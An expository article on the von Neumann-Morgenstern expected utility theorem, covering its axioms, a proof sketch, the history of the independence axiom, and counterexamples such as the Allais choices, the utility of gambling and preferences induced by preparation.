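# The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem and its assumptions about observation and conditioning

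## Lotteries, preferences and observations

The von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how a person's beliefs and desires bear on what they ought to choose. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, published in the 1940s, that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a handful of axioms ranks those gambles by a single number, their expected utility. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, calls their book the most influential in the history of the field.

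The theorem concerns a chooser who ranks gambles, and it does not involve learning. But the usual arguments for independence, its most disputed axiom, involve someone who sees how one chance event turns out and then chooses again. People who make these arguments assume that the chooser no longer cares about the outcomes that did not occur. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant argued that this assumption is mistaken and that expected utility theory depends on it. Whether he is right depends on distinctions that are easy to blur, so the terms need to be defined first.

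### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who is planning a long walk and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. The walk has three possible outcomes: the walker gets wet, stays dry while carrying an umbrella, or stays dry with both hands free. An outcome is a complete description of whatever the chooser cares about in one way things could turn out. So if the walker would also feel silly carrying an umbrella under a blue sky, "dry with umbrella" combines two outcomes that need to be listed separately.

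A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, adding up to one. If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry with no umbrella to carry. Taking the umbrella guarantees staying dry but having to carry it. A guaranteed outcome is also a lottery, with a probability of one on that outcome.

To prefer one lottery to another is to find it more desirable or more worth choosing. Someone who finds two lotteries equally desirable is indifferent between them. Many economists use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one thing over another when both are available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take preference to be a judgment that explains the choice. The two definitions can give different preferences when somebody sticks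 to a plan they no longer feel like following.

The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Give the walker a utility of 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with the umbrella and 10 for staying dry without it. Then:

- taking the umbrella: 1 × 5 = 5
- leaving it: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

A walker who maximizes expected utility takes the umbrella. If the three utilities are changed to 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker leaves it at home. The choice therefore depends on the spacing of the utilities as well as their order. The change moves "dry with umbrella" from halfway between the worst and best outcomes to only a third of the way up, which is less than the 40% chance of getting the best outcome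 by leaving the umbrella.

Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that the spacing between utilities had any basis. Someone who picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk has revealed an order, and any numbers in that order fit the choices equally well. As Schwarz recounts, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and von Neumann after him, answered by also looking at choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the method with someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. They are offered either Bangkok for sure or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is adjusted until they are indifferent. If that happens at three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam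 at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, and they never affect which of two lotteries has the higher expected utility. The method works only for someone who already values lotteries by their expected utility, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern needed axioms.

Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A pauper would be foolish to do the same, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

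### Four lotteries and a coin

The dispute over independence is easiest to follow through one pair of choices. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, slightly adapts them from a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The first choice is between 1A and 1B, and the second is between 2A and 2B.

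| Lottery | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1B | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| 2A | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2B | 45% | 0 | 55% |

The example chooser prefers 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Both preferences are easy to understand and sympathise with. 1A offers a sure million, which is a lot to put at risk. In the second choice, there is at least an even chance of winning nothing either way, so a 45% chance looks much like a 50% chance, and 2B's prize is five times as big.

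The second choice is the first choice preceded by a coin toss that gives the chooser nothing on heads and 1A or 1B on tails. This can be shown with a mixture of two lotteries, written pA + (1-p)C, which gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose p is a half and C is the lottery that pays nothing for certain. Mixing 1A with C gives a 50% chance of $1 million and a 50% chance of nothing, which is 2A. Mixing 1B with C gives a 45% chance of $5 million and a 55% chance of nothing (5% from 1B and 50% from C), which is 2B.

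This arithmetic shows only that the final probabilities agree. A further assumption, which decision theorists call reduction, is needed to conclude that a lottery played in stages is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. Under this assumption, which some theorists reject, "toss a coin, and on tails play 1B" is another description of 2B.

No set of utilities fits the example chooser's preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, $5 million has utility 1 and $1 million has utility x, then ranking 1A above 1B by expected utility requires x to be greater than 0.9. Ranking 2B above 2A requires 0.45 to be greater than 0.5x, so x must be less than 0.9. Yudkowsky explains that for someone who maximises expected utility, both choices depend on whether the extra $4 million would improve their life at least a ninth as much as the first million would. The coin flip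 that precedes the second choice doesn't affect that comparison, and the independence axiom forbids it from changing the chooser's preference.

### What an observation does to a lottery

Yudkowsky illustrates the second choice with a switch that has two positions, A and B, and a fair coin that someone will toss in a minute. If the coin lands heads, the chooser gets nothing. If it lands tails, the chooser gets 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. With the switch at B, the chooser holds 2B before the toss. If the coin then lands tails, the chooser holds 1B, a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing.

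The same step applies to any mixture. Someone who holds pA + (1-p)C and learns that the first branch occurred now holds A. The probabilities that came from C drop out, and dividing the rest by p makes them sum to one. In the coin example, the 45% chance of $5 million becomes 45/50, or 90%. The 55% chance of nothing includes 50 percentage points from heads, which drop out, and 5 from tails, which become 5/50, or 10%.

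Conditioning, or updating, means replacing one's probabilities after an observation with the probabilities given that observation. The probability of X given E is the probability that X and E both hold, divided by the probability of E.

Most observations are less tidy than a coin lying tails up, because they shift the odds without ruling much out. Return to the walker, with a 60% chance of rain, and hang a barometer in the hall. Suppose that its needle falls before 80% of rainy walks and before 30% of dry ones. This morning it has fallen. Before the walker looked, the probability of rain together with a falling needle was 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of a dry walk together with a falling needle was 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. A falling needle therefore had a probability of 0.6 in all, and rain accounts for 0.48 of it, so the probability of rain is now 0.48/0.6, or 80%. Bayes' rule is the general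 form of this sum:

P(rain | fall) = P(fall | rain) × P(rain) / P(fall)

Had the needle stayed put, the same working would have brought the probability of rain down to 30%.

With the first set of utilities, the walker's best choice depends on the reading. After a fall, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, against 5 for taking it, so the walker should take it. After a steady reading, leaving it has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the walker should leave it.

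### Acts and policies

Decision theorists draw such problems as trees. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* follows the convention that a square marks a choice point, with a branch for each thing the chooser could do, and a circle marks a chance point, with a branch for each thing the chooser could learn. Without the switch, the chooser decides after the toss, so the tree for the coin problem starts at a circle. The heads branch ends in nothing. The tails branch leads to a square, where the chooser picks between 1A, which ends in $1 million, and 1B, which leads to a second circle with a 90% branch to $5 million and a 10% branch to nothing.

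An act is what somebody does at one square. A policy, or plan, is a rule, fixed before any observation, that pairs each possible observation with an act. Drawing a policy means keeping one branch at every square and erasing the rest. The coin tree has one square and so only two policies, "1A if tails" and "1B if tails". These are the lotteries 2A and 2B, seen from the start of the tree.

The barometer problem has a square for each of the two readings, and so four policies. Regardless of the reading, always taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and always leaving it has one of 4. Taking it after a fall and leaving it after a steady reading has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, and doing the opposite has one of 3.2. The walker would also follow the best policy by waiting for the reading, conditioning on it and picking the better act, so it makes no difference whether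 this walker settles on a policy beforehand or decides after seeing the reading.

It does make a difference for the example chooser. When they compare policies before the toss, they prefer 2B, so they plan on "1B if tails". After the coin lands tails, they prefer 1A if they consider only what can still happen.

People often abandon plans because what they want has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Ulysses, who would most like to sail past the sirens untied and then carry on home to Ithaca. Sailing untied is an act he could choose, but he foresees that he would not keep to the policy of sailing untied and then carrying on home, because the song would make him want to stay. He therefore has himself tied to the mast. This chooser's plan and later choice also disagree, but the coin landing tails only gives them information and does not change their taste for money.

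They disagree because of the proviso that one should choose at each point based only on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson call this consequentialism, as many papers do, but moral philosophers use that word for something else, so "separability" is a safer name. Bayes' rule does not imply separability. It determines how likely $5 million is after tails, but not whether the chooser should now compare 1A and 1B as if there had never been a coin, or as parts of a plan that also covered heads.

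After observing something, must a rational agent ignore what would have happened if the observation had been different? Does the case for expected utility depend on the answer?

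## What the representation theorem proves

The proof of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem takes about a page. It derives a utility for each outcome from a chooser's preferences between lotteries, and the chooser doesn't observe anything at any step. Decision theorists call the result a representation theorem because the utilities represent preferences that the chooser already has. The proof relies mainly on independence and, to a lesser extent, on reduction.

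### The four axioms

Write A ≻ B if the chooser prefers lottery A to lottery B, and A ~ B if they are indifferent. Schmeidler and Wakker (1990), in *Expected Utility and Mathematical Expectation*, give a compact version of the modern axioms, which come to this:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ~ B.
- Transitivity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C, and likewise for indifference.
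- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture of A and C is worse than B. Both mixtures have to leave some chance of A and some chance of C.
- Independence: A ≻ B exactly when pA + (1-p)C ≻ pB + (1-p)C, for every C and every p above 0.

According to the theorem, someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility for each outcome such that they prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

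The easier half of the theorem shows that anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. The expected utility of pA + (1-p)C is p times that of A plus (1-p) times that of C. The C term is the same for pB + (1-p)C, so it cancels, leaving only the comparison between A and B, as independence requires. So nobody can reject independence and still rank all lotteries by expected utility. The other three axioms follow from ordinary facts about numbers. The harder half starts with the axioms and derives the utilities.

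### From preferences to numbers

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Completeness and transitivity then guarantee a best outcome, b, and a worst outcome, w. (If several tie, any of them will do.) Someone who is indifferent between b and w is indifferent between everything, so assigning every outcome the same utility fits their preferences. So suppose b ≻ w, and write L(p) for the lottery that gives b with probability p and w otherwise.

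The proof first shows that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. For example, L(0.7) and L(0.4) share a 40% chance of b and a 30% chance of w. In the remaining 30%, L(0.7) gives b and L(0.4) gives w. If C is the lottery formed from the shared part, it gives b with probability 4/7 and w with probability 3/7. Then L(0.7) is the mixture 0.3b + 0.7C, and L(0.4) is the mixture 0.3w + 0.7C. Since b ≻ w, independence gives L(0.7) ≻ L(0.4). The same division works for any p above q. This step also uses reduction, because it equates L(0.7), a one-stage lottery, with a two-stage lottery.

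Next, the proof finds, for each outcome x, a probability p that makes L(p) as good as x. That probability is 1 for b and 0 for w. For an outcome x strictly between them, L(p) is worse than x at p = 0, keeps improving as p rises, and is better than x at p = 1. So there is a dividing point, p*, with L(p) worse than x everywhere below it and better than x above it.

If L(p*) were better than x, then L(p*) ≻ x ≻ w, and by continuity some mixture of L(p*) with w would still be better than x. But mixing in w lowers the chance of b, so that mixture is L(p) for some p below p*, and every such L(p) is worse than x, which is a contradiction. A similar argument, which mixes in b, rules out x ≻ L(p*). By completeness, then, x ~ L(p*). No other probability works, because two different best-or-worst lotteries are never equally good. We call p* the utility of x, or u(x).

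The last step is substitution. Take a lottery A that gives outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The chooser is indifferent between x₁ and L(u(x₁)), so by independence they are also indifferent between A and the lottery that has L(u(x₁)) in place of x₁. (If the swap made A better, independence would imply that L(u(x₁)) was better than x₁.) Do the same for x₂ and the rest, and transitivity links the results. What remains is a two-stage lottery in which the only final outcomes are b and w. By reduction, it is worth the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall chance of b, and that chance is

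p₁ × u(x₁) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

which is the expected utility of A. So every lottery is exactly as good as a best-or-worst lottery whose chance of b is its expected utility. Since more chance of b is better, A ≻ B exactly when A has the higher expected utility, and the proof is complete.

In the umbrella example, the walker's utilities of 0, 5 and 10 become 0, 0.5 and 1 when divided by ten, so carrying the umbrella is as good as L(0.5). If the chance of rain is 60%, leaving it at home is L(0.4), so the walker carries it.

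*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists reduction as a fifth axiom. Many other statements of the theorem leave it out because they define a lottery as the probabilities of its final outcomes. On that definition, a two-stage lottery and its one-stage equivalent are the same object, so the chooser cannot treat them differently. These statements still assume reduction implicitly, and rejecting it makes it possible to keep the other axioms without their usual consequences.

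### Scale and zero point

Suppose a second set of utilities, v, also ranks every lottery correctly by its expectation. The chooser is indifferent between x and L(u(x)), so both have the same expected utility under v:

v(x) = u(x) × v(b) + (1 - u(x)) × v(w) = v(w) + (v(b) - v(w)) × u(x)

So v is u multiplied by a positive number, v(b) - v(w), plus a constant, v(w). Any such change keeps lotteries in the same order, because it multiplies every expected utility by the same positive number and adds the same constant. This uniqueness applies only when the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Cubing the expected utility of every lottery would also preserve their order, but the cube for a lottery would generally not be the average of the cubes for its outcomes.

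In practice, it is often easier to start from two familiar outcomes than from the best and the worst. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how to place outcomes that lie outside the two reference points. The holidaymaker's indifference between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff has already put Bangkok at 0.75, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. Suppose the holidaymaker also considers Lisbon and staying at home, and states two more indifferences:

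- Cardiff for sure is as good as an even chance of Lisbon or Amsterdam.
- Amsterdam for sure is as good as a two-thirds chance of Cardiff and a one-third chance of staying at home.

Half of Lisbon's utility has to equal 1, so Lisbon's utility is 2. Adding 2/3 to a third of the utility of staying at home has to give 0, so that utility is -2. Adding 2 to each utility and dividing the result by 4 gives a scale from 0 to 1.

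| Outcome | Amsterdam at 0, Cardiff at 1 | Home at 0, Lisbon at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 2 | 1 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 0.6875 |
| Amsterdam | 0 | 0.5 |
| Home | -2 | 0 |

These numbers also determine preferences between options the holidaymaker hasn't been asked about. A 70% chance of Lisbon and a 30% chance of staying at home has an expected utility of 0.8 on one scale and 0.7 on the other. On both scales, this is slightly higher than the utility of going to Bangkok for certain. If the holidaymaker doesn't prefer the gamble, they have violated one of the axioms or misjudged one of the three indifferences.

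### Where the example chooser fails

The example chooser has no utility function. If receiving nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, preferring both 1A and 2B would require the utility of $1 million to be both above and below 0.9. The proof shows which step fails.

Suppose that this chooser is indifferent between a sure $1 million and a 95% chance of $5 million. That fits their preference for 1A and gives $1 million a utility of 0.95. By substitution, 2A, a 50% chance of $1 million, should be as good as a 47.5% chance of $5 million. That is better than the 45% chance in 2B, yet the chooser prefers 2B. They are indifferent between a sure $1 million and a 95% chance of $5 million when these are offered alone, but not when a coin toss might leave them with nothing. Someone measuring their utility for $1 million would get a number above 0.9 by starting with a sure $1 million and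 a number below 0.9 by starting with a 50% chance of it.

The prizes don't have to be this large. *Projective Expected Utility* (La Mura, 2008) describes a similar pair of choices. People most commonly choose a sure $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, and a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with a 75% chance of getting nothing added beforehand. If $4,000 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, these choices require $3,000 to have a utility both above and below 0.8.

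### How independence went missing

The axioms in the 1944 book do not include independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed a complete ordering and a form of continuity. They also assumed that a mixture of two unequal things lies between them in value, and that the probabilities in a mixture of mixtures multiply in the usual way. They added a proof in the second edition, in 1947. The proof is correct, and economists wondered why it did not need independence when their own versions did.

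Fishburn and Wakker explain in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote their axioms for "utilities". Each of these utilities is in effect an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that the chooser finds equally good, rather than a number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered it obvious that people can combine events with probabilities, and inferred that "the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them".

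That inference assumes independence. Mixing two classes means picking a lottery from each, mixing those, and seeing which class the result belongs to. The result is definite only if it doesn't depend on which lotteries are picked, so swapping a lottery for an equally good one must never change the value of a mixture. The same substitution completes the proof above. For the example chooser, a sure $1 million and a 95% chance of $5 million belong to the same class, but combining each with a 50% chance of getting nothing gives two lotteries of different value. The 1944 axioms therefore can't describe this person's preferences or be used to identify which axiom they break.

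Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their procedure to adding masses. If two objects have the same mass, either can replace the other in a pile without changing the pile's total mass. Fishburn and Wakker point out that this is an empirical fact that experiments have confirmed beyond dispute. Experiments on people's choices provide much weaker support for the corresponding claim about lotteries.

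Several people noticed the gap at about the same time. Norman Dalkey explained it in a RAND Corporation memo in December 1949, which few people read. The economist Jacob Marschak and the mathematician John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) examined letters from the people involved and think it plausible that Nash found the condition on his own. Edmond Malinvaud published the explanation in terms of indifference classes in 1952. A year later, in the preface to their third edition, von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that their discussion had already covered what they called the "Samuelson-Malinvaud" axiom. The axioms that most people now learn are closer to a list that Niels Erik Jensen published in 1967.

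Fishburn and Wakker find the theorem's mathematics in earlier work on averages by Mitio Nagumo and Andrey Kolmogorov in 1930 and by Bruno de Finetti in 1931. De Finetti's version includes the condition that replacing part of a population with another group that has the same average leaves the overall average unchanged. This seems obvious for averages, but whether people should value lotteries in the same way is a separate question.

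### Samuelson's defence

The economist Paul Samuelson at first opposed the independence axiom, but he later became so closely associated with it that writers often credited him with inventing it. Moscati (2016) recounts in *How Economists Came to Accept Expected Utility Theory* that Samuelson was a severe critic of the theory in the spring of 1950. He came to accept it between May and September, while exchanging letters with Marschak, the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage.

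Friedman and Savage had claimed in 1948 that expected utility follows from an assumption weaker than independence, that a mixture lies between its parts in value. In their letters, Samuelson persuaded Savage that the theorem needs independence at full strength. Savage first won Samuelson over to independence with an argument about bets, but Samuelson soon found a reason he thought more convincing. Samuelson (1952), in *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom*, attributed his change of mind to "much brooding over the magic words 'mutually-exclusive'".

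He starts by contrasting lotteries with ordinary goods. Ordinary goods can be complements, as a left shoe is worth more to someone who also has the right one, so preferences between them can depend on what else is in the basket. The branches of a lottery are different, because only one of them can occur. In pA + (1-p)C, the chooser ends up with either A or C, so C cannot make A more or less useful. If A is better than B, then pA + (1-p)C should therefore be better than pB + (1-p)C. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made the same observation in 1944, in a passage that Dalkey and Marschak also picked up.

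*The Early Debates*, an online history of the subject, illustrates the point with two travel agencies. One offers a chance of a ticket to Paris and the other offers the same chance of a ticket to London. At both, a customer who doesn't get the ticket gets vouchers for London theatres instead. A customer who would rather go to Paris should choose the Paris agency, even though the vouchers go well with a trip to London, because no customer gets both a ticket and vouchers. Independence allows goods to complement each other only when they are part of the same outcome.

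Samuelson's argument removes one reason for violating independence, without requiring anyone to observe a result or make a second choice. It's less effective against people who have other reasons. The example chooser violates independence because a coin toss takes away the certainty of getting a million dollars, not because they think a million dollars goes badly with getting nothing. La Mura mentions someone who is indifferent between two outcomes but prefers an even chance of each to getting either one for sure. This person also knows that they will get only one of the outcomes.

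To rule out such preferences, Samuelson must also assume that a branch contributes to a lottery's value only through what would happen if that branch occurred. This doesn't follow from the branches excluding each other, because the chooser ranks the lotteries while every branch is still possible and could care about how the possibilities are spread. Samuelson's assumption is closely related to the one Garrabrant disputes, that someone who sees a coin land tails should stop caring about heads, but Samuelson applies it before anyone has seen the coin. Most later defenders of independence have relied on sequences of choices instead.

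### Doubts about completeness and continuity

Independence attracts most of the criticism, but von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about completeness. Someone might be unable to decide between a job in Oslo and a job in Lima. If they were indifferent, an extra $500 a year in Oslo would settle it. Often it doesn't, so they don't prefer either job but aren't indifferent between them. Completeness also covers every lottery over the outcomes, including ones that nobody will ever offer, an assumption that Schmeidler and Wakker call "heroic" in some settings.

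The usual reply is that gaps in someone's preferences can cost them money. Suppose this person will swap one job for the other whenever they have no preference between them. They could start with Oslo and the extra $500, swap it for Lima, then swap Lima for Oslo without the $500, which they like less than what they started with. They could avoid this by refusing all such swaps, but then they would also refuse to swap plain Oslo for Lima when the next offer was to swap Lima for Oslo with the extra $500.

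This shows only that gaps call for some care, not that they are irrational. Someone who remembers what they have given up, and never accepts anything worse, can make useful swaps without ending up worse off. People with gaps can also still choose. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, distinguishes an option that is at least as good as every other from one that no other option beats. Faced with both Oslo offers and Lima, the undecided person has no option of the first kind, but they can rule out plain Oslo and pick either of the rest. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of the theorem survives without completeness, because some utility function still gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility wherever the chooser has a preference.

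Continuity is less plausible when an outcome seems too bad to risk. Most people prefer $101 to $100, and $100 to death. Continuity implies that they would accept some small enough chance of death to get $101 instead of $100, which sounds reckless when put that way. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that nothing in logic prevents someone from preferring a middling outcome to every gamble between a better outcome and a worse one. The method of finding a matching probability then fails because no such probability exists.

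Defenders of continuity reply that probabilities can be very small. People cross a road to get to a slightly better restaurant, and their risk of dying on the way is far greater than one in a trillion trillion. Someone who would accept no chance of death for a dollar would also have to give up a dollar to remove any risk of death, however tiny, and nobody does this. The reply seems right about how people treat ordinary dangers. It has less force against someone who thinks that a particular outcome is infinitely bad, and such a person can consistently reject the axiom.

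Someone who rejects continuity can keep the other axioms. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that such a person chooses by comparing a list of expected utilities in order. For example, they might pick the lottery with the lowest chance of death and use money only to break ties. They still satisfy independence, because mixing the same chance of a third outcome into both lotteries changes neither comparison.

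None of these disputes depends on what people should do after an observation. The job offers come in sequence, but no chance event is resolved between them, and the risk of death belongs to a single gamble. Giving up completeness or continuity would not help the example chooser either, because they have two definite preferences that conflict with independence.

### What the theorem leaves open

A proof that certain preferences have a certain mathematical form can't establish that anyone ought to have them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the extra premises needed. One is that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms. Another is that the function constructed in the proof is the person's true utility function, and so measures how much they want each outcome. Economists have argued over that for decades, because the function is derived entirely from choices between gambles.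 The theorem only links these premises. The example chooser has no utility function, but can still ask why they should want one.

The theorem also applies only when the chooser knows the probabilities, as with dice or roulette wheels. Savage later extended the approach to people who have to judge the probabilities themselves.

The theorem does not involve time, which is its most important feature for the dispute about observation. The chooser compares the mixtures in the independence axiom at a single moment. When the proof divides a lottery into stages, it only groups probabilities, and nobody learns the outcome of the first stage. The probabilities stay the same throughout the proof, so it never uses conditioning.

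If the walker's preferences satisfy the axioms both before and after looking at the barometer, the walker has a utility function at each time, but nothing in the theorem requires the two functions to be the same. The walker could start to dislike umbrellas after the reading and still satisfy every axiom at both times. We need a separate principle about how preferences at different times should fit together to conclude that the walker should keep the old utilities and combine them with conditioned probabilities.

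The theorem is equally compatible with someone who never reconsiders. They could rank whole policies by expected utility before observing anything, choose the best one and follow it whatever they saw. Each policy is a lottery at the start, so their ranking satisfies all four axioms.

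## What the theorem assumes before its axioms

The axioms are about preferences between lotteries, and a lottery leaves out how many draws lead to the outcomes, how long the chooser waits, what they do in the meantime and how other people react to them. Anyone who applies the theorem to a real choice has to either assume that these things don't matter or include them in the outcomes. Several well-known counterexamples to independence arise because some of these things matter to the chooser but are left out of the outcomes.

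### The pleasure of taking a chance

Suppose a prize depends on two fair coins both landing tails. The chance of winning is one in four, the same as when drawing from a bag with one winning ticket and three blanks. Under reduction, the coins and the bag are equally good. Some statements of the theorem, such as the one in HET Website's online guide *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*, build reduction into the definition of a lottery, so the coins and the bag count as the same lottery.

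Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead made reduction an explicit axiom about combining probabilities. They asked whether a person might get some pleasure or displeasure from the mere act of taking a chance, and thought this axiom came closer than any of their others to ruling that out. They still considered the axiom plausible, at least until economists had a much more refined psychology.

The conflict appears with a gambler who gets 1 unit of pleasure from every draw or toss and would get 10 from the prize. The bag is worth 0.25 × 10 + 1 = 3.5. The coins are worth 0.25 × 10 + 1 + 0.5 = 4, because half the time there is a second toss to enjoy. This gambler prefers the coins, even though both gambles have the same chance of winning.

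Von Neumann and Morgenstern concluded that a special utility of gambling "cannot be formulated free of contradiction on this level". Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959) quote this passage in *A model for the experimental measurement of the utility of gambling* before describing what they believed was the first systematic attempt to measure such a utility. The passage is easier to understand given that von Neumann and Morgenstern had practically defined utility as the quantity whose expectation ranks lotteries, which excludes any separate utility of gambling. Harsanyi (1987) argued in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare* that people often misinterpret these utilities because they overlook this restriction.

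A gambler could also get a fixed thrill from any gamble, however many draws it takes. This person's preferences can satisfy reduction, but they violate independence. Suppose their utility is equal to dollars and the thrill is worth $5. They value an even chance of $99 or $98 at 98.5 + 5 = 103.5, so they choose it over a sure $100 and always end up with less money than they could have had. Under independence, replacing first one prize and then the other with $100 must improve the gamble each time, because $100 is better than either prize. The sure $100 must therefore be better than the original gamble.

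Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, show that the problem is general. They consider people who rank gambles by expected utility but use a separate scale for certain outcomes, an approach related to Fishburn's *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* (1980). Even if both scales rank outcomes in the same order, a difference between them leads to violations of stochastic dominance, the rule that shifting probability towards better prizes never makes a lottery worse. Diecidue and colleagues think this is why economists mentioned the utility of gambling for a century but rarely built a theory of it. They also speculate that these violations are the contradiction von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind.

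The two-scale model fits the chooser from the coin problem. Let $0 be worth 0 and $5 million be worth 1, and let $1 million be worth 0.95 when it is certain but only 0.85 as a prize in a gamble. Then 1A beats 1B by 0.95 to 0.9, and 2B beats 2A by 0.45 to 0.425. But an even chance of $1 million or $5 million is worth only 0.925 on these numbers, so the chooser would take a sure $1 million instead, even though the gamble can't pay less. The model explains the original pair of choices quite well, but it doesn't make them look any more reasonable.

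Diecidue and colleagues mention more sensible reasons to treat certain and risky prizes differently. A risky prize may require a contract, or its owner may have to wait until the uncertainty resolves to enjoy it, whereas a sure prize is available at once.

### Decisions made while waiting

In 2013 kilobug, a user of the online forum LessWrong, published *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*. Kilobug prefers a trip to Ecuador to a laptop, and a laptop to a trip to Iceland. Independence therefore requires kilobug to prefer an even chance of Ecuador or the laptop to an even chance of Ecuador or Iceland. But the second lottery guarantees a trip, so kilobug can ask for time off work, buy a backpack and apply for a passport before learning the destination. With the first lottery, kilobug might do all this and then receive the laptop.

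To make the reversal exact, suppose a trip to either country is worth 10 with the right gear and 6 without it, and a laptop is worth 9. The traveller can get only one set of gear and must get it before the draw.

| Lottery | Best preparation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador for sure | Ecuador gear | 10 |
| Laptop for sure | None needed | 9 |
| Half Ecuador, half Iceland | Either set of gear | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 |
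| Half laptop, half Iceland | Iceland gear | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5 |

The traveller prefers Ecuador to the laptop, but prefers the laptop when each is mixed with an even chance of Iceland. The traveller doesn't enjoy or fear risk, and every number in the table is an ordinary expected utility. Samuelson argued that one branch of a lottery cannot make another more or less useful because only one of them occurs. The case shows a limit of that argument, because the same suitcase has to suit both possible trips.

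Fixed costs have the same effect. In the discussion below the post, kilobug considers a grandmother who tosses a coin to decide which of two grandchildren gets a present. A trip around the world is worth $2,000 to one of them, but it requires $100 of passport paperwork in advance. A driving licence is worth $1,850 and needs no preparation. If the grandchild is certain to get the present, the trip is better, at $1,900 against $1,850. With a coin toss, the licence is better, at $925 against $900, because the trip's expected value is halved to $1,000 but the paperwork still costs the full $100.

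Economists had already met this problem when studying saving and spending. *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) gives the example of someone who may get a large promotion in a few years. If they learn now that they will get it, they can spend more today by saving less or borrowing. If they have to wait to find out, spending more now risks leaving them with debts and a small salary. So two lotteries with the same probabilities over future income can have different values because one resolves sooner.

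These are called induced preferences because they come from what the person plans to do with the prizes. The early papers on them are Mossin's *A Note on Uncertainty and Preferences in a Temporal Context* (1969) and Spence and Zeckhauser's *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions* (1972). Even if someone's preferences over consumption satisfy every axiom, their induced preferences over income generally don't have an expected utility form.

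The reason is short enough to give in full. Write u(x, a) for the utility of prize x to someone who has made preparation a. Before the draw, a lottery L that gives prizes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ has the value

V(L) = the largest value, over all preparations a, of p₁ × u(x₁, a) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ, a)

For any one preparation this is an expected utility, and independence holds. But different lotteries call for different preparations, and switching between them breaks independence. The switch always has the same kind of effect:

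V(pL + (1-p)M) ≤ pV(L) + (1-p)V(M)

On the left, a single preparation has to serve both L and M, and it can't do better with either one than the preparation best suited to it. The right-hand side is the value of finding out whether one has L or M before preparing. The difference between the two sides is therefore what early news is worth. A traveller who learned the destination before buying gear could count on 10 instead of 8, so the news is worth 2. (A later section covers the general theorem that free information never hurts someone who maximizes expected utility.)

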